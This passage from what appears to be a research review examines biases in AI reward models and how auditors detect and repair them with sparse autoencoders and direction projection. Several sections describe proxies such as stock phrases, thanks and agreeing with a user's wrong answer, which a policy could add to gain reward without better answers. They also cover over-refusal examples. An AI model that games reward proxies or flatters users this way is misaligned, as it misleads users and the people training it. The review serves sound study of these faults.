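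When the question asked for something good, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for something bad. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

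The base models had the same leanings before any reward training. The researchers showed this partly by treating the difference between two language models as a reward model. In theory, reinforcement learning with a reward r turns a model π₁ into a model π₂ that satisfies

π₂(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)),

where β sets how strongly the reward changes the model. Solving for r gives log π₂(y | x) − log π₁(y | x), up to a constant and a scale. This is the reward that would have turned the first model into the second.

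The raw difference is unreliable for tokens that neither model would ever use, so the researchers weighted it by the token's average probability:

score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p and q are the token's probabilities under the first and second model. A token that goes from 10% to 30% gets a score of 0.22. One that goes from 0.0001% to 0.01% has a much larger ratio but a score of only 0.0002. Going from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score of about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models that the researchers tested.

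They then trained their own reward models from these two base models, using the same data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. In tests with different amounts of data, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. That amount did not close the gap between reward models built on Qwen and those built on the other two. In another developer's reward models, a large gap remained even after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities.

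An auditor can't find this kind of bias by inspecting the preference data, because the bias predates the reward model's training on that data. But the evidence comes from very short answers, and Christian and colleagues did not train policies to test whether they pick up the same values.

### Who decides what counts as a bias

Wang and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.5 make this decision, then review it themselves. Hardly anyone would object to the decision about triple spaces. The advice to see a mental health professional is more debatable. In one pair, the original answer says there is no credible evidence for a claim about a stolen election, and the rewrite adds that the user could seek support if the topic is causing distress. Some users would find this patronizing, while others might appreciate it.

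The definition also leaves out some features that a developer would want to know about. "Hope this helps!" raised the reward model's score by about 0.9 points, but it doesn't count as a bias because the judge showed no preference for or against it. A policy could add the phrase to every answer and earn a higher reward without improving the answers.

*RewardExplainer* relies on human labels to flag possible mistakes and on GPT models to filter them. If a label is wrong, a sound preference can look like a bias. Whether a preference is a bias also depends on context, since stating "80–90% confidence" is misleading if the policy made up the number but useful if it has evidence.

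There is no correct ranking of values such as agency and communion against which to check a reward model, and Christian and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the ideal behavior of a reward model is unclear. But developers can spot a problem without deciding whether "love" should rank above "freedom". If two reward models learn from the same preferences and still rank the words differently, the difference can't come from the people who supplied those preferences.

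Bias against identity words is harder to judge from one-word answers. In the search for longer answers, "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring responses to both "the greatest thing ever" and "the worst thing ever." Such an answer to the second question should score low, but the 2025 study treats the low scores on both questions as a sign that the model devalues the word itself. A better test would use counterfactual pairs, ordinary sentences that differ only in the group they mention, as auditors did with toxicity filters.

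A developer could also ask people, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, about the biases that survive an automated search. That would be expensive for the hundreds of features that Wang and colleagues' search tests on each topic, but it should be affordable for the final ten.

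## Sparse features inside reward models

The searches in the previous section identified possible biases from the text of answers and comparisons of their scores. An auditor can instead use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look inside the reward model, where some features might be proxies that nobody had thought to test.

### Early searches for features that move the reward

In an early attempt, described in a 2023 LessWrong post, Luke Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained small language models with reinforcement learning and looked for traces of the reward inside them, rather than studying a separate reward model. (Luke Marks is not the Samuel Marks who worked on SHIFT.) In one experiment, the reward for a text was the sum of human sentiment ratings for its words. In another, it came from a classifier that detected positive sentiment in film reviews. The researchers trained two SAEs of different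 sizes on each of the layers that had changed most, kept the features that appeared in both, and had GPT-4 describe them.

In the film-review experiment, GPT-4 described 21 of 50 features as detecting opinions or reviews of films. But it also described 13 of 50 features in the original model this way, which the researchers thought was very unlikely to be right. All the sample text came from film reviews, so a feature for negative opinions in general would have looked like a feature for negative film reviews. The researchers concluded that they couldn't show the model had internalized its reward.

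A later LessWrong study examined an actual reward model, an open one with 7 billion parameters trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. The author studied SAEs with about 32,000 features each, which a collaborator, Jannik Brinkmann, had trained on six of the reward model's layers. The author shortlisted 300 features using an approximation similar to SHIFT's, then ablated each one separately. The search used the 2,000 pairs of responses with the largest gaps in score.

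Some features lowered the reward, including ones for repeated text, "I don't know" and web addresses. Others raised it, including ones for an exchange of thanks and for admitting that the user is right. The author tested these by editing short answers to simple questions. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. Adding that the assistant had been wrong and the user was right also raised the score, both for that answer and for answers about *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets.

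These edits are good evidence that the model relied on the phrases, at least in short answers like these. An irrelevant exchange of thanks doesn't improve an answer, so rewarding it is a mistake. The evidence about the features is weaker. Ablating the five most important web-address features did not close the gap in score, and ablating three features for admitting an error removed only part of the bonus. Edits based on two other kinds of feature, for film titles and famous names, did not work.

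One reader asked whether the SAE was necessary, since someone could read high-scoring answers, notice that they contain more thanks, and add thanks to another answer to see if its score rises. The reader said that AI labs already work this way and found the preference for long answers by doing so. The author replied that features also help isolate an effect. For example, someone who shortens an answer may also delete its final period, and the SAE would show that a second feature had changed. But the author had not compared the two approaches, and did not expect the current version to find unknown proxies across a large dataset. The reader's objection still has some force, because Wang and colleagues' search later discovered the triple-space bias without using any activations.

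### Choosing training pairs by their safety features

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used SAE features to find the training pairs that teach a reward model about safety. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs of responses from two safety datasets, then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on activations at the end of each sentence. They gave each feature i the score

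sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

Here hᵢ⁺ is the feature's total activation over all preferred responses, and hᵢ⁻ is its total over all rejected ones. C is the average of hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ across features, and it stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 90 and 10 scores 0.40, while one with totals of 9 and 1 scores only 0.07.

GPT-4o then read examples for the features with the largest positive or negative scores and rated their relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The researchers kept 32 features with a rating of 5. This filter makes sense for studying safety, but it discards the features that an auditor looking for proxies would most want to see. A feature for a stock phrase could separate preferred from rejected responses very well, and the filter would remove it because the phrase is unrelated to safety.

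To score a training pair, the researchers measured how strongly each response activated the features associated with preferred responses, subtracted how strongly it activated those associated with rejected responses, and divided the difference by the response's length. The pair's score is the preferred response's result minus the rejected response's. They swapped the labels of the highest-scoring 5% of pairs and trained a new reward model. The table compares its accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench with that of models trained after choosing the labels to swap in other ways.

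| How the pairs were chosen (1-billion-parameter model) | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No labels swapped | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| At random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the pairs | 91.9% | 76.8% |
| Largest difference in reward | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| SAE features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

The features picked out pairs that mattered mainly for safety. Having a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the pairs worked much worse, which partly answers the LessWrong reader. A stronger model might have done better.

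Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger one. Removing random pairs left the smaller model between 91.2% and 93.0%, so the gain is only slightly outside the range of chance variation.

Some low-scoring pairs are clearly mislabeled. In one, a user asks how to exploit someone's personal information without getting caught, and the preferred response helps them. But in another, the user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The preferred response gives writing advice, while the rejected one refuses because it misreads the request as being about poisoning people. This label is right, and a reward model needs examples like it to learn not to reward over-refusal. A developer who removed pairs by score alone could lose these examples along with the mislabeled ones.

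Shi and colleagues also tested directly whether a reward model relied on one of the features. Multiplying the feature's activation by five raised the scores of preferred responses by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 ordinary chat pairs. The test is small, but it shows that the feature affects the score, mainly where safety is at issue.

### A reward built from SAE features

In an ordinary reward model, later layers can transform a feature in many ways before it affects the score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, designed a reward model, SARM, that avoids this. They cut a language model off at its middle layer, attached an SAE's encoder there, and calculated the reward as

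r(x, y) = Σ wᵢ zᵢ

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i at the last token of the answer, and wᵢ is a learned weight. The version built from an 8-billion-parameter model has 65,536 features, and at most 192 of them are active for any one answer. An auditor can therefore list every term in the score.

The design didn't make the model less accurate. This version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, while a conventional 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork scored 71.8. Replacing the trained SAE encoder with a random one of the same size reduced the score to 68.4.

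The researchers describe features that sound legitimate, such as "calculations and programming" and "ethical considerations," which raise the reward, and "derogatory and offensive," which lowers it. They do not report finding a proxy, but some of their examples look suspicious. Two of the three texts for the calculations feature end with the answer in a box, the usual format for final answers in math datasets. One of the three texts for the ethics feature is a stock closing line that invites the user to ask more questions.

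If these features respond mainly to the box and the closing line, the model is rewarding presentation. An auditor could test this by removing both from the text and checking whether the features' activations fall. SARM makes the weights easy to read, but someone still has to work out what each feature responds to, and half the layers of a large language model process the text before the feature is computed.

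### SteerRM: removing Markdown features

Sun and colleagues used SAEs to repair a known bias, the preference for answers in Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. Their method, SteerRM, doesn't require any training of the reward model. It has three steps:

1. **Write matched pairs.** GPT-4.1 mini writes answers in Markdown and then copies of them with only the markup removed. The researchers kept 500 pairs, split evenly between code, math, reasoning and general chat.
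2. **Rank the features.** The reward model reads both versions of each answer. For every SAE feature, the researchers average its activation over the tokens and subtract the plain version's average from the Markdown version's. They then calculate

   score = μ̄ / (σ̄ + ε)

   where μ̄ is the feature's average difference over the 500 pairs, σ̄ is how much that difference varies between pairs, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They rescale both μ̄ and σ̄ to run from 0 to 1.
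3. **Ablate the top ten.** Whenever the reward model scores an answer, the method sets the ten highest-ranked features to zero and replaces the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction.

This strength–stability score favors features that respond to Markdown both strongly and consistently. A feature with μ̄ = 0.6 and σ̄ = 0.2 scores about 3, while one with μ̄ = 0.8 and σ̄ = 0.8 scores about 1, despite its stronger average response.

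The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection trained on the base model Llama 3.1 8B and not on any reward model. They reconstructed the reward models' activations well in layers 0 to 9 but much worse in later layers, so the search covered only those first ten. Most of the top 100 features were in the first few layers.

The matched pairs revealed two formatting features that an auditor would not have found from their published labels. One was active on Markdown headings and code blocks, but its automatically generated label refers to software installation instructions. The other was active on the asterisks and underscores that mark emphasis, but its label mentions data structures and functions in programming.

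### What the repair did on RM-Bench

RM-Bench tests whether reward models prefer correct answers when style varies. It covers chat, math, code and safety, and its three splits differ in which answer has the better formatting. The table shows average accuracy for six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Split | Answer with better formatting | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The correct one | 88.1% | 83.0% | −5.1 |
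| Normal | Neither | 74.1% | 73.1% | −1.0 |
| Hard | The wrong one | 46.2% | 53.5% | +7.3 |

A model biased toward Markdown gets some Easy questions right only because of formatting, so a successful repair should lower its Easy score somewhat. A model unaffected by formatting would do about equally well on all three splits. The gap between Easy and Hard was 42 points before the repair and 30 points after it, so most of the bias remained.

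The loss on Normal is harder to justify because formatting gives neither answer an advantage there. The loss was small, but it occurred in all six models and reached 2.2 points in one.

The SAE itself could cause some of these changes. SteerRM replaces the original activations with an imperfect reconstruction, which might change the ranking of two answers even if it ablated no features. Running RM-Bench with reconstruction alone would test this, but Sun and colleagues do not report doing so. They measured only how far reconstruction moved the scores, which was 0.65 to 1.14 points in layers 0 to 9. We can't tell from this how many rankings changed, because moving both answers' scores by the same amount doesn't affect accuracy.

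Another of their tests provides indirect evidence that the choice of features clearly matters a lot, and that SAE reconstruction alone probably doesn't explain the original 9.2-point gain on Hard. When they used only 50 matched pairs to rank the features for a Skywork reward model, just three of the ten selected features were the same as before. Accuracy then rose by only 0.8 points on Hard and fell by 4.6 points on Normal, even though the activations still passed through an SAE. With 100 pairs, six of the ten features matched, but the gain on Hard was still only 1.4 points.

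Sun and colleagues also tried the method on a reward model built on Gemma 2, where accuracy on Hard rose from 39.1% to 44.8%. To test for politeness bias, they added phrases such as "glad to help" to wrong answers in 200 math and code questions. The Skywork model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, and ablating politeness features raised it to 66.0%. These results suggest that the method can work on more than one model family and on biases other than Markdown, although the politeness effect amounts to about ten questions.

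### Using one model's features to repair another

The six reward models share a base model, so the same SAEs fit all of them. Sun and colleagues tested whether a developer could select features once and reuse them. They took the ten features selected on the Skywork model and ablated them in each of the other five models. The table compares the results with those from ablating features selected on each model itself.

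| Reward model | Hard: original | Hard: own features | Hard: Skywork's features | Average: original | Average: own features | Average: Skywork's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM | 53.7 | 61.0 | 67.9 | 70.5 | 70.8 | 71.1 |
| QRM | 47.5 | 54.9 | 56.1 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 67.3 |
| RewardBench 2, instruct | 43.8 | 50.1 | 52.0 | 70.1 | 70.8 | 67.9 |
| RewardBench 2, base | 51.0 | 54.4 | 52.3 | 69.9 | 69.2 | 64.9 |
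| Tulu 3 | 33.9 | 44.2 | 62.3 | 66.5 | 68.1 | 60.0 |

The paper describes this as strong transfer because accuracy on Hard rose in every case, but the overall average fell for four of the five models. The exception, URM, is a further-trained version of the Skywork model, so transfer to it should be easiest.

Tulu 3 had the largest gain on Hard and the largest loss overall. Its accuracy on Easy fell from 91.9% to 54.2%, below its new accuracy on Hard. The repair therefore seems to have replaced a preference for Markdown with a weaker preference against it. Accuracy on Normal also fell, from 73.8% to 63.4%, so Tulu 3 must have used some of the ablated features for more than comparing formats. A developer who looked only at the Hard split would have chosen Skywork's features over Tulu 3's own.

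Sun and colleagues argue that a repair like this needs an SAE, because subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations was much more damaging. But this subtraction is only one of several possible repairs that don't use an SAE.

### Correcting the score instead of deleting features

A developer can also leave the activations unchanged and use the SAE features to adjust the final score. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) compares this approach with suppressing features. In one test, the researchers added a sentence to the better answer in each pair warning that it might be harmful or misleading, and a sentence to the worse answer stating that it was helpful and safe. They kept the pairs where this reversed the reward model's preference.

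For one repair, the researchers found the features that the edits had made more active and suppressed them. For the other, they trained a small linear layer that reads all the SAE features and adds a correction to the reward. They trained it to restore the right order in edited pairs, with a penalty for changing scores in unedited ones. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model on Anthropic's safety data. The result in the first row follows from how the researchers selected the pairs.

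| Repair | Correct on unedited pairs | Correct on edited pairs | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 83.0% |
| Suppress features | 74.8% | 60.5% | 57.9% |
| Learned correction | 93.9% | 95.2% | 82.6% |

Suppression lowered the general test score by 25 points, probably because the suppressed features also helped the model judge ordinary answers. The learned correction barely changed the score. It can give each feature a different weight and use one feature to offset another.

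However, the correction had been trained on pairs with the same kind of edit. When the edits were paraphrases designed to reverse the preference, it restored the right order in only 33% of cases, and suppression did so in 44%. It's also debatable whether reacting to the warning was a mistake, since a person told that an answer may be misleading has some reason to trust it less, even if the rest of the answer is unchanged.

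Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, used an SAE-like network to measure biases and then edited only the reward head. They trained particular entries of the network to track attributes they had named in advance, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. The method can estimate which of these attributes matters most in a new dataset without knowing which answers are better, but it can't discover a proxy they didn't name.

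Their results show that a feature can be useful for detecting an attribute but give the wrong direction for removing it. Editing the reward head along the network's own dictionary direction for an attribute raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split by an average of only 0.5 points across five reward models. They then used the feature's activations to calculate a new direction from how the model's hidden state varied with the attribute. Editing along that direction raised accuracy by 6.2 points.

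Liu and colleagues limited how much each edit could reduce accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs, which gives some protection against overcorrection. But their main results cover only tests that target bias, and the Tulu 3 example shows why the Easy and Normal splits matter too.

### Features of good reasoning that track complete answers

SAE features can also seem to represent quality when they mostly represent something simpler. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for features of good reasoning in an ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used texts that a model had written during reinforcement learning, labeling 1,000 high-reward texts "good reasoning" and 1,000 low-reward texts "bad reasoning," and then trained an SAE on the activations.

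The researchers measured the separation between the two groups with a silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly distinct clusters and about 0 for overlapping ones. The score was 0.005 with all 16,384 features. It rose to 0.79 when they used only features that individually distinguished the groups and mapped them to two dimensions. A high score was to be expected, because they had selected those features for separating these same texts.

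The researchers then checked what else differed between the good and bad texts. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the good texts and 69% of the bad ones. All the good texts closed their reasoning section properly, compared with 83% of the bad ones. The good texts were also much longer. A classifier that used only these three properties reached an AUC of 0.70. Another, which counted words and phrases and used no activations, reached 0.83, or 0.75 on held-out texts. The researchers concluded that the features mostly tracked whether the text contained a complete, well-formed solution.

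This explanation probably covers only part of the difference. The AUC of 0.70 varied a lot between test splits, and the word-counting classifier did just as well after the researchers removed the formatting cues. The good and bad texts must therefore also differ in their other wording, which could reflect the topic, the difficulty of the problem or the reasoning itself.

A public SAE not trained on these texts had no features that separated the groups. The researchers take this as a sign that their own SAE had fitted its dataset. They did not train an SAE on similar texts without sorting them by reward, so they can't tell how much of the effect came from the sorting.

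The study's activations came from a language model and nobody altered the features, so it doesn't show that any reward model relies on completeness. It does give auditors an easy way to check a supposed reasoning feature before accepting the label, by testing whether length, a boxed answer or simple word counts separate the same texts. SARM's "calculations and programming" feature would be a good candidate for this check.

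Completeness can also be legitimate to reward. If a math problem asks for a final answer, a solution that stops halfway is worse than one that finishes. But rewarding a wrong answer because it is boxed would be a mistake.

### What compression does to features

Some developers try to prevent proxies during training by adding an information bottleneck, a layer that limits how much information reaches the reward head. A penalty, β, controls how strict the limit is. The developers hope the model will keep what it needs to predict preferences and lose the spurious details.

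*Compression at a Cost* (Liu and Shukla, ICML 2026) tested this on reward models trained with safety data. Liu and Shukla trained SAEs on the activations just before and after the bottleneck and compared which features survived at different values of β. The features they classed as spurious disappeared, but safety-related features also became weaker. On RewardBench, ordinary reward models had a higher average score than the best model with a bottleneck.

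The benchmark result is stronger evidence than the disappearance of a feature, because it doesn't depend on how anyone interpreted the features. SAE features often fail to activate on text that contains their concept, so a missing feature is weaker evidence that the information is gone. Counterfactual pairs could settle the question. If adding a spurious property such as bold text to an answer still raises its score from a model with a bottleneck, the model has kept the preference even though the SAE no longer has a feature for it.

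## Removing bias directions from reward models

Sun and colleagues used an SAE to weaken reward models' preference for Markdown. If a developer can already name the bias and write matched pairs for it, a simpler method may be enough. Fein and colleagues reduced several biases by projecting one or a few directions out of the final hidden state, just before the reward head turns it into a score.

They tested five reward models. Three are from Skywork's second generation, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), is also built on Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth is an older, much weaker model from 2023, built on DeBERTa.

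For each bias, they calculated a difference-of-means direction p from the hidden states at the last token. When the reward head is linear, the score of a hidden state h is w · h, where w is the head's weight vector. In that case

w · (h − (h · p)p) = (w − (w · p)p) · h

The left side scores the projected hidden state, and the right side scores the original hidden state with an edited reward head. The two repairs are therefore the same, so a developer can edit the head once instead of projecting the hidden state for every answer. The formula also shows that the method is limited, because it changes how much the score depends on p in the same way for every prompt.

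### Newer models that penalize long answers

For the length test, Fein and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write two solutions, one correct and one incorrect, to each school math problem in a set from GSM8K. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after projection.

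| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model has the classic length bias. It looked accurate on long correct solutions only because it preferred long solutions in general. After projection removed that preference, it did no better than guessing.

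The other four models made the opposite error and often scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, and Fein and colleagues think the curation went too far. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training models with and without the curation. Some of the penalty on long solutions may be justified, since a small language model wrote the padding and could have introduced mistakes.

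Projection closed most of the gap between short and long solutions for three of these four models and barely affected accuracy on the short ones. For Skywork's Llama model, the gap shrank only from 7.5 to 5.5 points.

### Hedging, stated confidence and position

For hedging, the pairs contrasted "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..." Fein and colleagues argue that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. All five models penalized hedging too heavily. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, accuracy was 22.6 percentage points lower on average than when both were direct. Projection removed almost all of this penalty.

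On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Skywork's Qwen3 8B model had preferred the direct version of the correct answer almost every time, whether it got the question right itself (99.8%) or wrong (98.7%). After projection, it usefully distinguished between the two cases, preferring the direct version for 69.6% of the questions it got right and 49.7% of those it got wrong. However, it now preferred an unnecessary hedge for nearly a third of the questions it got right.

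The effect also depends on how much of the bias component is removed. In another test, the researchers added "confidence: low," "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and checked whether the reward model preferred higher confidence on questions it could answer. For Skywork's Qwen3 8B model, removing the full component raised the correlation between preferring high confidence and being able to answer from 0.18 to 0.39, but removing one and a half times the component reduced it to almost zero. For Skywork's Llama model, removing the full component lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half left it unchanged. The Llama model's preference for high confidence apparently contained some information about which questions it could answer.

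Projection had a less consistent effect on position bias. On multiple-choice math questions, the DeBERTa model's accuracy depended heavily on where the correct option appeared, with a standard deviation of 27.7 points across the four positions. Projection reduced this to 4.3 points. For Skywork's Llama model, the standard deviation was 7.6 points before projection and 7.7 after.

### Do the repairs work on other text?

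Fein and colleagues first checked whether the repairs made the reward models less accurate overall. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when they removed the length direction, and it was also 69.3% when they removed the length, hedging, position and confidence directions together. They counted a repair as harmless if they could rule out a loss of more than 5 points, which is a generous standard, since 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard. Removing the length direction lowered accuracy most for the DeBERTa model, by 2.2 points.

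They then looked for signs that the directions still tracked the right properties. The hedging repair changed the preferred answer in 257 RewardBench 2 comparisons. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each answer expressed on a scale of 1 to 10, and the newly preferred answers averaged 3.3, compared with 2.4 for the old ones. The length repair reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 for AllenAI's model. Removing an unfair penalty on long answers should raise the correlation, but an auditor who looked only at that number would conclude that the repair had created a length bias.

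Best-of-N selection is closer to how developers use these models. For each of 807 new GSM8K questions, a small Llama model wrote 64 solutions and each reward model picked one. Among solutions to the same question, the average absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Yet the share of correct picks rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, and that gain came from the DeBERTa model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the other four changed by more than 0.2 points.

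The repair had little to fix in those four models because their correlations were already between −0.03 and 0.03. The penalty for long solutions was large when the correct solution was nearly three times as long as the wrong one, but the 64 candidates seldom seem to have triggered it. A real bias can therefore have almost no effect on the answers a particular policy produces.

On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, answers chosen by the repaired models had length-adjusted win rates of 51% to 54% against the original models' choices, except for AllenAI's model, at 46%. The direction removed in this test came from comparing the longest and shortest of 64 answers to each prompt. Longer answers often say more, so removing it may have reduced sensitivity to content as well as length, as with the unbalanced direction in the toy model.

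The comparison between answers to the same prompt matters because it is the only one best-of-N makes. An earlier method by Huang and colleagues estimates how reward depends on length across all prompts and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval, it cut the correlation between reward and length across the whole pool of answers from 0.32 to 0.04. Within a single prompt, however, the average correlation was 0.12, slightly higher than without the correction.

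### Why sycophancy resisted removal

Fein and colleagues tested a simple form of sycophancy by having the user suggest an answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward models could answer without help, the models still preferred agreement between 24% and 63% of the time.

Projecting out the agreement direction doesn't cleanly fix a reward model's bias toward agreeing with users, because agreeing is sometimes right. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points when it recognizes an answer as correct and 3 points when the answer agrees with the user. It then scores a wrong answer that agrees with the user above a correct one that doesn't, and projection would correct this ranking by removing the 3 points. But if the question is too hard for the reward model to recognize the correct answer, no answer gets the 2 points. The user's suggestion may then be the only evidence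 of which answer is correct, and without it the model can only rank the answers at random.

The real models lost helpful agreement in this way. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, projection reduced the rate at which Skywork's Qwen3 8B model accepted wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. On questions the model got wrong by itself, the rate at which it accepted correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. For AllenAI's model on math questions, both rates got worse. Its acceptance of wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and its acceptance of correct ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

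A separate test suggests why. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the final hidden states to distinguish agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one. Its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.77, compared with 0.81 to 1.00 for length and hedging. The final states contain much less linearly readable information about whether agreement is justified, so a linear edit has little information to use.

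### Recognizing which model wrote an answer

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favor the writing style of particular language models. For ten language models, they calculated how probable each answer was under one model compared with the others:

Δsₘ(x, y) = sₘ(y | x) − median of s(y | x) over the other nine models

Here s is the log-probability of answer y to prompt x, divided by the answer's length in bytes. They then correlated Δsₘ with the reward across 4,800 answers.

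The correlations were weak on average, with a mean size of 0.08 to 0.12 depending on the reward model, but some were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text that was relatively probable under Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. These correlations didn't simply come from the reward models' own base models. Both reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B correlated more strongly with Qwen2.5 7B than with Llama 3.1 8B, and the one built on Qwen3 0.6B correlated slightly negatively with its own base model.

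*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) examines whether reward models learn which of 21 language models wrote a response. A news summary described the finding as being about which lab wrote the response, rather than which model. The data came from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rated answers from these models and the author of each answer was known.

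They trained 25 copies of a reward model with 1 billion parameters on different subsets of the data. Each preference pair was in the training data for 20 copies and held out from the other five, which allowed them to calculate

memorization = P(correct when the pair was in training) − P(correct when it was held out)

They then trained another small network to predict these quantities from properties of the pair. Which models wrote the answers was one of the strongest predictors. On held-out pairs, the reward models did much worse when people had rejected an answer from a generally favored model or chosen one from an unpopular model. The drop was moderate when such pairs were in the training data. The reward models had apparently learned which models' answers people usually prefer and memorized some of the exceptions.

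The two studies support each other, since one found sensitivity to style in finished reward models and the other found a way that training could produce it. But both report only correlations. People preferred some models' answers for good reasons, and text that resembles Qwen2.5's may be better. Neither study tested reliance on style directly by rewriting an answer in another model's style while keeping its content fixed.

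It's also unclear whether model style resists linear repair, as Fein and colleagues say it does. They report the results of projection for sycophancy, but for style they report only how well a linear classifier could detect it. Removing one direction lowered that classifier's AUC from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62. For length, which they class as easy to repair, removing one direction left an AUC of 0.51–0.77. By this measure, a single direction captures style at least as well as length.

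Verhoeven and colleagues also recommend testing reward models on answers from language models that wrote none of the training answers. If the same models wrote both sets, a reward model can score well by recognizing which model wrote an answer. In a second dataset, where the same model wrote all the answers to each prompt, the reward models used a different shortcut and memorized preferences from people recruited in a later wave. Verhoeven and colleagues traced this shortcut through the participants' education level.

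### HARVE: removing several directions at once

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) edited the reward head to remove several faults at once. They first built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs of good and flawed answers covering 13 kinds of fault. For 784 pairs, two attorneys prepared questions and good answers about law, policy and compliance. GPT-5 mini then rewrote each answer to introduce one fault while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark.

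The eight reward models tested chose the good answer 68% to 84% of the time overall, but some did much worse on particular types of flaws. When the flawed answer lacked necessary caveats, one 3-billion-parameter model chose the good answer only 21% of the time. This is another example of a reward model penalizing hedging, in this case where the hedging was needed.

For each reward model, HARVE takes the three or four legal and professional faults on which it does worst. It looks only at training pairs that fooled the model, and averages the difference between the flawed answer's final hidden state and the good one's. If P is the projection onto the space spanned by the resulting directions, the new reward head is

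w_new = w − αPw

With α = 1, this is the same operation as Fein and colleagues' projection, but the selected values of α ranged from 1.1 to 2.5. The edited head's sensitivity to each direction is (1 − α) times the original, so any α above 1 reverses the model's response. At α = 2.5, the model penalizes the flawed direction 1.5 times as strongly as it used to reward it.

The table averages the results for all eight models. The comparison method fine-tuned each reward model on the same kind of pairs, mixed with five times as many ordinary ones.

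| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | HARVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted faults | 62.3% | 69.6% | 86.2% |
| Other faults in RewardHackBench | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| RM-Bench, Hard split | 56.4% | 57.0% | 61.7% |

HARVE repaired the targeted faults far better than fine-tuning did, without training the reward model. Its effect on other faults was small, and accuracy on them fell for three of the eight models, although the paper's text reports a gain for all eight. Nearly half of the total improvement on RM-Bench came from one model, RM-Mistral, whose score rose from 44% to 65%.

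RM-Bench is also not a fully independent test, because the researchers considered it when choosing α. They used only its Hard split, which can't reveal an overcorrection like the one in Tulu 3.

A control experiment suggests that HARVE does more than correct for length. When the researchers removed only a style direction, estimated by comparing long and short good answers, accuracy on the targeted faults fell by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the part of each fault's direction that was unrelated to style raised accuracy by 5.3 points, while removing the full directions raised it by 16.7.

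### BiasReducer: choosing edits for each dataset

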